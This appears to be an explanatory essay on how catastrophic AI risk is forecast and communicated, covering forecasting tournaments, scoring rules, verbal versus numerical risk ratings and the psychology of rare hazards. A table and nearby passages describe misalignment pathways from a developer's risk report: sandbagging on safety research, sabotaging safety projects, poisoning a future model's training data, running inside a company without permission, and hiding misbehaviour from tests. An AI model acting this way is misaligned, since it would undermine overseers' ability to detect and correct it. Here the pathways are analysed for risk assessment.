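Confidence in a safety case also differs from the probability that the system is safe. If evaluators are 95% confident in an argument, there is a 5% chance that it fails, but a failed argument does not always lead to catastrophe. If the risk of catastrophe when it fails is 1%, the risk from argument error is 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000. To reduce that risk to one in a million, the evaluators would need 99.99% confidence in the whole argument. If the argument had only seven independent components, they would need about 99.9986% confidence in each.

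## How forecasters estimate rare outcomes

A forecaster can estimate the probability of a catastrophe without writing out a step-by-step argument. Forecasting panels collect these estimates from many people and combine them. The estimates show that informed people disagree widely, but nobody has found a good way to check how accurate they are. In one case, changing a question's format changed the typical answer by a factor of several hundred thousand.

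### What panels ask

Many people who work on AI have a "p(doom)", their best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine these odds, and that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction while others define it more broadly. Two people who both say 10% may therefore be estimating the probability of different events.

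Panel organisers try to avoid this by defining the event and setting a deadline. The Forecasting Research Institute counts an event as a global catastrophe if it kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Its extinction questions use a threshold of about 5,000 survivors. Panellists give a probability for each deadline and explain their reasoning in writing.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

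From June to October 2022, the institute ran a tournament in which 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters" estimated risks from AI, nuclear weapons and disease. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts, usually about events no more than two years away. Participants debated their forecasts and could earn money by persuading others.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the probability of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups were furthest apart on AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. The AI experts also disagreed with one another, with a quarter saying 0.25% or less and another quarter saying 12% or more.

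Months of debate hardly changed these numbers. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as Bayes' rule requires. They find it less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, since they wouldn't face the embarrassment of being proved wrong for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

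Some participants gave more mundane explanations in comments on the institute's announcement. They described slow written discussions among teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous people, and one recalled waiting more than a week for feedback. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The gap between the medians may therefore partly reflect who agreed to take part.

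### Why the two camps disagree

The institute then arranged a more intensive debate between people who were sceptical about AI risk and people who were concerned about it. The two groups remained about 20 percentage points apart on the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. Participants spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain the continued disagreement.

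They also looked for questions that would have answers by 2030 and might bring the camps together. The answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to close the gap by only about 1 percentage point. The camps were much closer on whether AI would have severe negative effects on humanity within the next thousand years, including extinction, major falls in population and very low well-being. The sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Many of the sceptics evidently thought AI could go badly wrong, but not as soon or as completely as the concerned group feared.

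### What the 2026 panel expects

The institute now surveys a standing panel every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists, and the surveys also include superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity. These are the expert medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026):

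| Deadline | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If AI progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The institute describes the difference in risk as roughly fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the difference for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

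Panellists expect smaller disasters to be much more common. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance. Panellists most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Neither requires a misaligned model, because a hacker can use a model that follows instructions, and an aligned model can introduce an error by accident.

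### Percentages and odds

The institute found the largest effect of question format when it surveyed the public alongside the 2022 tournament. It asked 912 college graduates for percentages, and their median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample filled in the X in "1 in X" after seeing ten reference events, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. For extinction from any cause, it fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000.

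Either format could distort the answers. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may write 1% because it looks like the smallest ordinary percentage, while someone who has just read that a newborn has about a 1 in 10 million chance of becoming president may choose a number close to that. The survey changed the format and added the reference events at the same time, so we can't tell which change lowered the answers. A reader of the institute's announcement proposed separating the two causes by having one group answer in percentages after seeing very rare events, such as death by lightning, and a second group answer in odds after seeing mostly common ones, such as a die landing on 5. If the second group still gave much lower answers, the odds format would be the likely cause.

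An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but it probably mattered less for tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities or already had views on the subject. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect would matter. If a change of format lowered the AI experts' answers by a factor of 600, a thousandth of the factor by which the public's answers fell, their 3% estimate would become 1 in 20,000.

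The definition of the event may have a similar effect. Vasco Grilo, a commenter on the institute's plans, pointed out that if the population fell to 5,000 people, 99.99994% of humanity would have died. He suspected that many forecasters were imagining losses of 99% to 99.99%, which are probably much more likely, and suggested asking about several intermediate levels of loss.

Morris (2023) and the institute set out plans in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that include testing whether good forecasters can tell tiny probabilities apart at all. One test would check whether their answers contradict one another, and another would use simulated worlds in which researchers know the true probability. The institute also planned to ask whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning, because people often find comparisons easier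 than absolute numbers. Two years later, it still listed better methods for low-probability forecasts as future work.

### Why scoring barely helps

Forecasters usually earn trust by being right. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a catastrophe doesn't happen, forecasts of 0.1% and 0.001% score

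0.001² = 0.000001 and 0.00001² = 0.0000000001

Forecasts of 0.1% and 0.001% differ by a factor of a hundred, but if the catastrophe doesn't happen, their Brier scores differ by only about 0.000001. On an ordinary question, someone who says 60% instead of 50% and turns out to be right improves their score by 0.09. The forecaster who said 0.001% would need about 90,000 questions, all without a catastrophe, to gain that much over the one who said 0.1%.

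The logarithmic score, −ln(probability given to what happened), penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. If the catastrophe occurs, the forecast of 0.1% scores 6.9 and the forecast of 0.001% scores 11.5. If it doesn't occur, their scores differ by only about 0.001, which is too little to separate the two forecasters clearly.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with the probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always reports the true probability, while the other says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. They calculate that each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for us to be 95% sure that the first had the better logarithmic score,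 and about a trillion with the Brier score.

This goes too far, because their two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either score. Only about 1,000 of these would concern events with a true probability below 1%. The rule of three gives a simpler check. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, the 1% is probably too high. Testing forecasts of 0.1% this way takes about 3,000 events. An organiser could collect that many questions about rare events, but they would not be about AI catastrophes, and skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another.

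### Near-term and conditional questions

The tournament included short-term questions partly to find out whose long-term forecasts deserve more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* analyses the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by 2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts had given 8.6%.

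Forecasters' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so the results don't favour the worried or the unworried forecasters. Many of the questions could not have settled the matter, because the two groups gave similar answers to them, and an event that both groups consider equally likely is not evidence for either view when it happens.

Some forecasting skill does seem to last beyond two years. *Long range subjective probability* scores forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Both kinds of event are rare, but they have happened before, unlike extinction from AI.

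Conditional questions ask how likely an outcome is if something else happens first, as the 2026 panel's questions did for slow and rapid AI progress. They can show which developments would change a forecaster's estimate, and organisers can score them if the condition is met. But the answers may reflect correlation rather than cause and effect. A world with rapid AI progress might also have weaker regulation or more international conflict, so slowing AI down would not necessarily reduce the risk from 10% to 2%. Morris proposes asking how likely an outcome is under a particular policy, which would be more useful to a government choosing between policies.

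### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring, another way to avoid waiting until 2100, asks people to predict another group's forecasts and rewards those who come closest. If the other group is trying hard to find the truth, the best strategy should be to try equally hard. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the method worked as well as ordinary scoring in studies of topics such as Covid-19 policies. But they note that it assumes both that more effort brings people closer to the truth and that participants have no easier way to guess what others will say. For human extinction caused by AI, there may be too little evidence for effort to help, and anyone can now look up the medians from the 2022 tournament.

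Reciprocal scoring also can't reveal a mistake that everyone shares. In the tournament, people who were better at predicting others' views gave lower estimates of risk. This is a reason to take low estimates more seriously only if people who are better at predicting others' views also tend to be better at judging how dangerous AI is.

Questions about other people's opinions are also easy to misread. A panellist who expects 30% of colleagues to call AI progress "rapid" in 2030 has not given a 30% probability of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the standing panel, after readers objected to how it had presented a question of this type.

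### Combining the answers

Suppose three forecasters put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1% and 10%. The simplest way to combine them is the mean, which is about 3.4%. The median is 0.1%. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, converts each probability p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p), multiplies the three odds together, takes the cube root and converts the result back into a probability. It gives about 0.22%.

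| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, 0.1%, 10% | 3.37% | 0.1% | 0.22% |
| 0.0001%, 0.1%, 10% | 3.37% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% | 0.37% | 0.1% | 0.10% |

The mean is appropriate if one of the three forecasters is right and we have no idea which, because there is then a 1 in 3 chance that the risk is 10%. But the mean depends almost entirely on the highest forecast, so one careless answer can dominate it.

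The median of a group's forecasts limits the effect of careless answers because it doesn't depend on how far the other forecasts are from the middle. Using the median makes sense if extreme forecasts are mostly noise, but it discards a real warning if a forecaster who gave an unusually high estimate, such as 10%, knows something the others don't.

The geometric mean of odds treats the forecasts as estimates based on the same evidence, each as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by that factor. It gives very low forecasts a lot of weight, perhaps too much, because a single forecast of zero makes the result zero. Seven people in the 2022 tournament forecast a zero probability of extinction caused by AI. In the discussion of *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates defended this method as a reasonable default but accepted that there was also a reasonable argument for the simple mean.

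On the tournament's short-term questions, the median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. It is unclear whether the same holds for AI catastrophe. Combining forecasts cancels errors that point in different directions, but it can't correct a bias that most of the forecasters share.

### Should these forecasts guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only a few ways, and that none works here. Insurers can use records of past accidents, but there is no comparable record for AI extinction. Astronomers can calculate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with observations of thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a theory of AI that would allow a similar calculation. Forecasters are left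 with their own judgement, which is hard to check by scoring.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They argue that a government owes the public an explanation when it restricts what people can do based on such an estimate, and that it can't give one.

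Molly Hickman of the forecasting website Metaculus, who had previously worked for the Forecasting Research Institute, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. She argues that people who refuse to give numbers still make claims about the future, such as calling a risk "negligible". Numbers also show how opinion changes as evidence arrives. Metaculus forecasters put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion. This is a good argument for forecasting in general, but it doesn't fully answer Narayanan and Kapoor, because the Metaculus forecasters had troop movements to watch and a result within weeks.

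Another of her examples supports her case, perhaps unintentionally. She imagines someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, thinks a certain huge cyberattack has a 1% chance of happening, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if it did. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. If the person had said only "very unlikely" each time, nobody could have spotted the contradiction.

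A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objects that uncertainty also undermines the essay's own claims. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, which is a confident claim about something they consider unpredictable. They recommend policies that are helpful even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asks why policies shouldn't also have to be helpful if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom, which is a reasonable political principle but doesn't reduce the risk.

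The two sides are closer than the essay's title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, and they accept that forecasts of extinction may be useful to companies. Their evidence shows that a government shouldn't treat 3% as a measurement, or choose between 0.38% and 3% by comparing the groups' credentials. The forecasts are more useful for showing which assumptions the camps disagree about and how a panel's opinion changes when it answers the same question again.

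### Forecasts about one deployed model

All of these forecasts are about AI in general. No forecasting panel appears to have published a probability that a specific deployed model will cause a catastrophe because it is misaligned, which is the kind of judgement developers make in risk reports.

Evaluators can't simply convert a general forecast into one about a particular model. The 2026 panel's forecast of a 0.08% chance of catastrophe by 2030 covers deliberate misuse and every AI system in the world, including ones nobody has built yet, so one current model should account for only part of that risk. But the forecast leaves out disasters that kill fewer than 10% of humanity and sabotage before 2030 that leads to a catastrophe later, both of which a risk report has to consider.

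A panel could estimate the risk from a single model by forecasting the steps that lead to a catastrophe. For a hypothetical coding assistant, an organiser might ask how likely it is that an outside reviewer will confirm within a year that the assistant tampered with safety research. The organiser could score the forecasts when the year ends, but undetected tampering would count as no tampering. Outside panellists would also lack the transcripts and monitoring records that the company's staff can read.

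## What "very low" and "low" tell a reader

Anthropic states its overall ratings of misalignment risk in words, whereas forecasting panels ask for numbers. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk that misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 would substantially enable catastrophic outcomes as "very low but not negligible". The rating specifies an event but no probability or time period, so a reader can't tell whether it covers a month of use or all future consequences of the model's actions.

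### What the reports give in place of numbers

For each of its eight pathways to a catastrophe, Anthropic rated how often the model would have to misbehave (frequency) and how difficult the hardest single action would be (complexity). It then graded each reason for thinking the pathway unlikely as strong, moderate or weak. These are four of the eight:

| Pathway | Misbehaviour required | Model's apparent lack of motive | Monitoring and similar safeguards |
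|---|---|---|---|
| Working below its ability on much safety research | High frequency, low complexity | Strong | Weak |
| Sabotaging particular safety projects | Low frequency, high complexity | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoning a future model's training data | Moderate frequency, moderate complexity | Strong | Moderate |
| Running inside the company without permission | Moderate frequency, high complexity | Moderate | Weak |

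Sabotage that would require a model to misbehave constantly is less worrying, because the alignment tests would probably have shown some sign of it. Complex sabotage is also less worrying, since the model has more chances to make a mistake that somebody notices.

These grades help a critic find the weak points. For a model running without permission, one safeguard is graded moderate and the other weak, and Anthropic's summary table lists no further moderate or strong reason for confidence. But there is no rule for combining the grades, so nobody can work out whether this pathway is twice or fifty times as likely as sabotage of a particular project.

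Anthropic gave a number for at least one smaller question. It thought selective sandbagging would be unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed for a specific experiment or safeguard. A reader who thinks the true factor is ten can dispute that number more easily than a word like "weak".

The meaning of "low" also changes within the February report. Its summary rates three of the four risks it covers "very low", two of them with "but not negligible" added, and the fourth "low", which makes "low" one step above "very low". The next paragraph describes all four risks as "low", so there the word includes "very low".

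Anthropic also applied its sabotage rating, "very low but not negligible", to two different risks: the risk its own models add, and the risk across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices. If there were ten such developers of equal size, the second risk would be nearly ten times the first, and the rating would have to be wide enough to cover both.

### The case for words

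The main argument for using words instead of numbers is that a number can make a guess look like a measurement. In October 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor reposted their essay against extinction forecasts as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. In a new introduction, they argue that these forecasts "launder vague intuitions and fears through a facade of quantification". People are used to probabilities that come from a tested method, so they tend to trust a numerical estimate more than a verbal one, even when both come from the same hunch.

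Narayanan and Kapoor do not accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is by two writers who claim no special expertise in AI but draw on their experience of environmental debates. They recommend examining the pathways to a catastrophe, and the assumptions and mathematics behind any seemingly precise probability. Anthropic's pathway tables do some of this without using probabilities.

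Words also leave room for judgement. They let Anthropic move to "low" in August to allow for errors in its reasoning without saying how likely those errors were. Lewis and colleagues advise against absolute estimates without good data, which is another reason to use words.

These are good arguments against publishing a single figure such as 0.03%, but much weaker ones against publishing a range. An evaluator who can't say whether a risk is nearer 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000 can publish both figures so that readers know how uncertain the estimate is.

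### The case for numbers

The people who write a phrase together may disagree about what it means. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, gave an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 he and his colleagues reported that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

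A developer and its reviewer could also use the same word for different probabilities. Anthropic and METR both called the catastrophic risk from automated research "low", but the probabilities they had in mind could have differed by a factor of ten.

Verbal estimates are also hard to prove wrong. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. He gave an event and a deadline, which is more than most risk ratings do. But if no such disaster happens, readers who took "reasonable chance" to mean 50% may think he was badly mistaken, while the outcome will hardly surprise those who took it to mean 5%.

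Replacing these labels with numbers only partly solves the problem, because scoring forecasts against outcomes barely distinguishes one tiny probability from another. Numbers are more useful for measuring change and for estimating the steps that lead to a catastrophe, some of which happen often enough to check. If "very low" means 1 in 100,000 and "low" means 1 in 50,000, Anthropic's August change from "very low" to "low" doubled the estimated risk. If "low" means 1 in 1,000, the estimate rose a hundredfold. Someone deciding whether to keep the models in use would want to know how large the increase was.

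A number without a clear event and period can mislead too. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI could kill all humans and that he personally put the chance of this within the next decade at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He was also one of two internal reviewers of the pilot report by Bowman and colleagues, which rated the risk "very low". The two estimates are compatible because the pilot report assessed models already in use in the summer of 2025, while Hubinger's figure covers ten years of AI development and systems nobody has built yet. A reader who saw only "very low" and "more than 10%" might reasonably think one of the estimates was dishonest.

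### How people read probability words

The best-known experiments on this problem concern the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The panel defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%, "unlikely" as at most 33%, and "very unlikely" as at most 10%.

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked volunteers to read sentences from the panel's reports and estimate the probabilities they were meant to convey. The answers often fell outside the official ranges, even when the volunteers had the definitions in front of them. Budescu and colleagues repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages for *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (2014). People consistently read the words as closer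 to 50% than the panel intended, giving "very unlikely" too high a probability and "very likely" too low a one.

Printing the numerical range beside the word in the sentence brought people's answers closer to the official meaning and helped them tell the words apart. It also made answers more alike across languages, though some errors remained. This suggests that a risk report should give the range wherever the rating appears, not only in a glossary at the front.

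AI evaluators couldn't use the climate panel's scale without changing it. Its lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0 to 1%, so a catastrophe with a 1 in 200 chance would get the same label as one with a 1 in a million chance. In August, Anthropic called unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely". On the panel's scale, that could mean a probability of 9%, which is probably far more than Anthropic meant.

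Harris and Corner (2011), in *Communicating Environmental Risks*, also found that people gave the same probability word a higher number when it described a severe outcome than when it described a neutral one. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) offered one explanation in *Tactful or Doubtful?*. If a doctor tells patients that they will "possibly" go deaf, the patients may suspect the doctor of breaking bad news gently, and so take "possibly" to mean a higher probability than they would if the doctor were talking about insomnia.

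When evaluators think a catastrophe is improbable, both effects are likely to lead readers to take "very low" as a higher probability than the evaluators meant, especially if readers suspect the company of softening the news. The size of this error for AI risk reports is unknown. The climate studies used words for probability, such as "unlikely", whereas "low risk" might describe the probability, the harm or both.

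### When numbers don't help either

"1 in 100,000" may not tell most people much more than "very low" does. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) described a chemical plant where an accident could kill people living nearby. They gave different groups different probabilities of an accident, including 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million, and asked how safe the plant seemed. The groups' answers barely differed, although the highest of these risks was a hundred times the lowest.

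The researchers then tried giving people something to compare the plant with, such as the risk of dying in a car accident. They concluded that people need fairly rich context to judge differences between low probabilities. People could judge them when the researchers described more familiar situations and gave the probability of each, which let people compare the plant with risks they already had some feeling for.

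A person who sees only one tiny probability has nothing to compare it with, so they will probably react mostly to the thought of the accident. This would also help explain why reference events may have changed the public's forecasts of extinction so much. A reader needs the number, but also needs to see how it compares with other risks, and this second need is missing from the debate over whether to use words or numbers.

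### How the press read the August change

In February, Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported that Anthropic considered the risk "low, but not negligible", although the company had written "very low". Anyone who remembered that article and heard in August that the risk was now "low" could have concluded that nothing had changed.

In August Axios correctly wrote that the risks were still low but not as low as before. The Japanese trade site ITmedia called the change a rise of one step, in *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. Anthropic never said how big a step was, so "one step" sounds more exact than it is. ITmedia's headline also mentions a model that deceives humans and eliminates its rivals. If severity affects readers in the way Harris and Corner found, they will take "low" under that headline to mean a higher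 probability than they otherwise would.

Other outlets misreported the change. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) divided the risks into catastrophic harms, such as help with biological weapons, and "smaller hazards". SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) repeated this division and placed the change from "very low" to "low" in the second category. But misalignment is the first threat in Anthropic's report, and the rating is for catastrophic risk. SC Media's readers would have been left thinking that a minor problem had become slightly more likely.

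One security blogger, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), wrote that the rating had moved up "in severity". This may just mean that the rating rose, but readers could think Anthropic now expected a worse catastrophe. An AI-generated summary on an OECD monitoring site, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), stated that Anthropic was withholding Model 2 because of increased concern about misalignment and cybersecurity. However, the company had told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it never intended to release.

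The Next Web complained that most coverage led with the rating rather than a more serious problem in the report. For eleven months, filters meant to stop the models from helping with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats. The duration and count given for that failure told readers more than a one-word change in the rating.

Readers couldn't have worked out the size of the change, because Anthropic had also changed what it was rating. The August rating covered newer models, left out honest mistakes and, according to Zvi's summary, measured expected harm.

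### One rating rewritten

The August rating could have included the event, the period and a range. The version below includes all three for a developer in Anthropic's position. All its numbers are invented, and most come from the earlier calculation about models that can hide their misbehaviour.

> The risk is low, at about 1 in 3,500, with a plausible range of 1 in 12,500 to 1 in 465. This is the probability that misaligned actions by our current models, between 15 July 2026 and 15 July 2027, contribute substantially to a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity before 2050. The range is wide mainly because the models may be much better at hiding misbehaviour than our tests suggest. We think there is a 10% chance of this, in which case the risk would be about 1 in 465. Our February estimate for the same event, over a year of use, was 1 in 20,000.

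The rating needs two periods because a model could sabotage safety research years before the resulting catastrophe. The February figure shows that the estimated risk has risen almost sixfold. For readers outside the field, the developer could describe familiar risks above and below 1 in 3,500, as Kunreuther and colleagues recommend.

A critic can also change one assumption and see what happens. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that the models can hide their misbehaviour, and accepts the other figures, would get:

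(0.00008 × 0.7) + (0.00215 × 0.3) = 0.000701

This is about 1 in 1,400, or two and a half times the developer's estimate.

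## When people give rare hazards too much weight

A reader who understands "1 in 3,500" exactly as the developer meant it can still overreact to it. A homeowner who pays $5,000 to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a $100,000 house has paid fifty times the expected loss of $100. This is an example of rare-hazard aversion, which means giving a rare, severe hazard more weight than its expected harm alone would justify. The term is not established in psychology, and it describes the behavior without explaining it or implying that it is a mistake.

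One explanation is that people overweight small probabilities, so the homeowner acts as if the chance were higher than 1 in 1,000. Another is probability neglect, in which the homeowner focuses so much on losing the house that the probability hardly affects the decision. A third is dread, which makes some kinds of hazard trouble people more than others that would do the same expected harm.

Researchers can distinguish overweighting of small probabilities, neglect of probability, and dread by making the hazard ten times less likely and seeing how much less people will pay to avoid it. People who overweight small probabilities will pay less, but still more than a tenth of the original amount. People who neglect probability will pay almost as much as before. People who only dread the hazard will pay more to begin with, but should still cut that amount to a tenth.

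### Overweighting small probabilities

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory to describe how people actually choose between risks. In this theory, people multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight instead of its probability. Because a decision weight is not a belief about how likely the outcome is, someone can know that a loss has a 1% chance and still choose as if it had a 4% chance.

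To measure these weights, Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, had 25 graduate students choose between gambles and sure amounts of money. The median student treated a 1% chance of losing $400 as about as bad as a certain loss of $14, although the expected loss was only $4. For losses, this formula fitted the typical student's choices:

w(p) = p^0.69 ÷ (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

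Here p is the stated probability and w(p) is its decision weight. For a 1% chance, p^0.69 is 0.0417 and (1 − p)^0.69 is 0.9931. Their sum is 1.0348, which becomes 1.0508 when raised to the power 1/0.69, so the weight is 0.0417 ÷ 1.0508, or about 4%. A 10% chance gets a weight of 17%, but a 50% chance gets 45% and a 90% chance gets 77%, so people underweight large probabilities.

For a one-in-a-million chance, prospect theory's formula gives a weight of about 1 in 14,000, which is 72 times the probability. But the lowest probability in the experiment was 1%, and Tversky and Kahneman claim a reasonably good fit only between 5% and 95%. They warn that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them. Many of the probabilities that matter in a risk report are very small, so we can't use prospect theory to predict which of these errors evaluators will make.

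The students in that experiment were also thinking only about money. In *Exaggerated Risk*, Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2009) offered some students choices such as one between a 1% chance of losing £400 and a sure loss of £20. Others chose between a 1% chance of losing luggage worth £400 and paying £20 to insure it. The sums and probabilities were the same, but the students were more cautious about the luggage. As the probability of loss rose, the share of cautious choices fell from 90% to 17% for the gambles, but only from 100% to 60% for the insurance.

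Kusev and colleagues found evidence that people exaggerate a risk more when they can easily recall similar events. If the same is true of AI, a month of news about rogue agents could make readers more cautious about a stated risk of 1 in 3,500, even if they still believed the number.

### The case for probability neglect

In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) argue that frightening, easily pictured outcomes cause probability neglect. People may pay nearly as much to remove one risk as to remove another that is 20 times as likely. Sunstein and Zeckhauser think this leads individuals and governments to spend too much on unlikely disasters.

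*Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001) reports an experiment in which participants imagined that they might receive a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and stated how much they would pay to avoid the risk. The median was $7 for a 1% chance of a shock and $10 for a 99% chance, so a 99-fold increase in risk raised the payment by a factor of only 1.4. When the bad outcome was a $20 penalty, the same increase in risk raised the payment 18-fold.

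Overweighting could explain the penalty result but not the shock result. When Tversky and Kahneman raised the chance of losing $400 from 1% to 99%, the sure loss people treated as equivalent rose from $14 to $380, a factor of 27.

Still, the shock experiment doesn't show that people overreact to small risks. If avoiding a certain shock is worth $10 to someone, avoiding a 1% chance of one is worth about 10 cents, so $7 is far too much. But if avoiding a certain shock is worth $700, $7 is right for the 1% chance and $10 is far too little for the certain shock. Each participant also saw only one probability, as in Kunreuther and colleagues' chemical plant study, so they had nothing to compare it with.

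Sunstein and Zeckhauser tested much smaller probabilities. They asked law students for the most they would pay to remove a cancer risk caused by arsenic in drinking water. Some students read only that the risk was of cancer, while others read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful". These are the mean answers at Harvard, with medians in brackets:

| Risk removed | Plain description | Gruesome description |
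|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $241 ($100) | $250 ($100) |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $59 ($25) | $211 ($200) |

With the plain description, students would pay about four times as much to remove a risk ten times as large. Overweighting would produce roughly this ratio if Tversky and Kahneman's formula held for such small risks. With the gruesome description, the mean amount was nearly the same for both risks, and the median was higher for the smaller one.

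The students who read the gruesome description were in effect willing to pay $211 million per cancer avoided when the risk was 1 in 1,000,000, but only $25 million when it was 1 in 100,000. These values are hard to reconcile. However, the exact figures mean little, because one group had only 13 students and everyone had to choose from seven amounts between $0 and "$800 or more". Sunstein and Zeckhauser accept that an earlier version of the experiment at the University of Chicago was too small for firm conclusions.

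Sunstein and Zeckhauser describe a study in which people reacted the same way to a 1 in 100,000 risk from nuclear waste as to a 1 in 1,000,000 risk. People did distinguish between larger and smaller risks from radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in basements. They attribute the difference to outrage, because other people create nuclear waste, while nobody is to blame for radon.

### How well the finding has held up

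Rottenstreich and Hsee also asked 40 people to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When the prize was certain, 35% chose the kiss. When they had only a 1% chance of getting the prize, 70% did, which fits the theory that probability matters less for emotional outcomes. But when Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with 7,218 people in *Many Labs 2*, they found a small difference in the opposite direction, with 51% choosing the kiss when the prize was certain and 47% when the chance was 1%.

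The original result was probably due to the small sample. However, Klein and colleagues did not repeat the shock experiment, and the entry *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists no other attempt.

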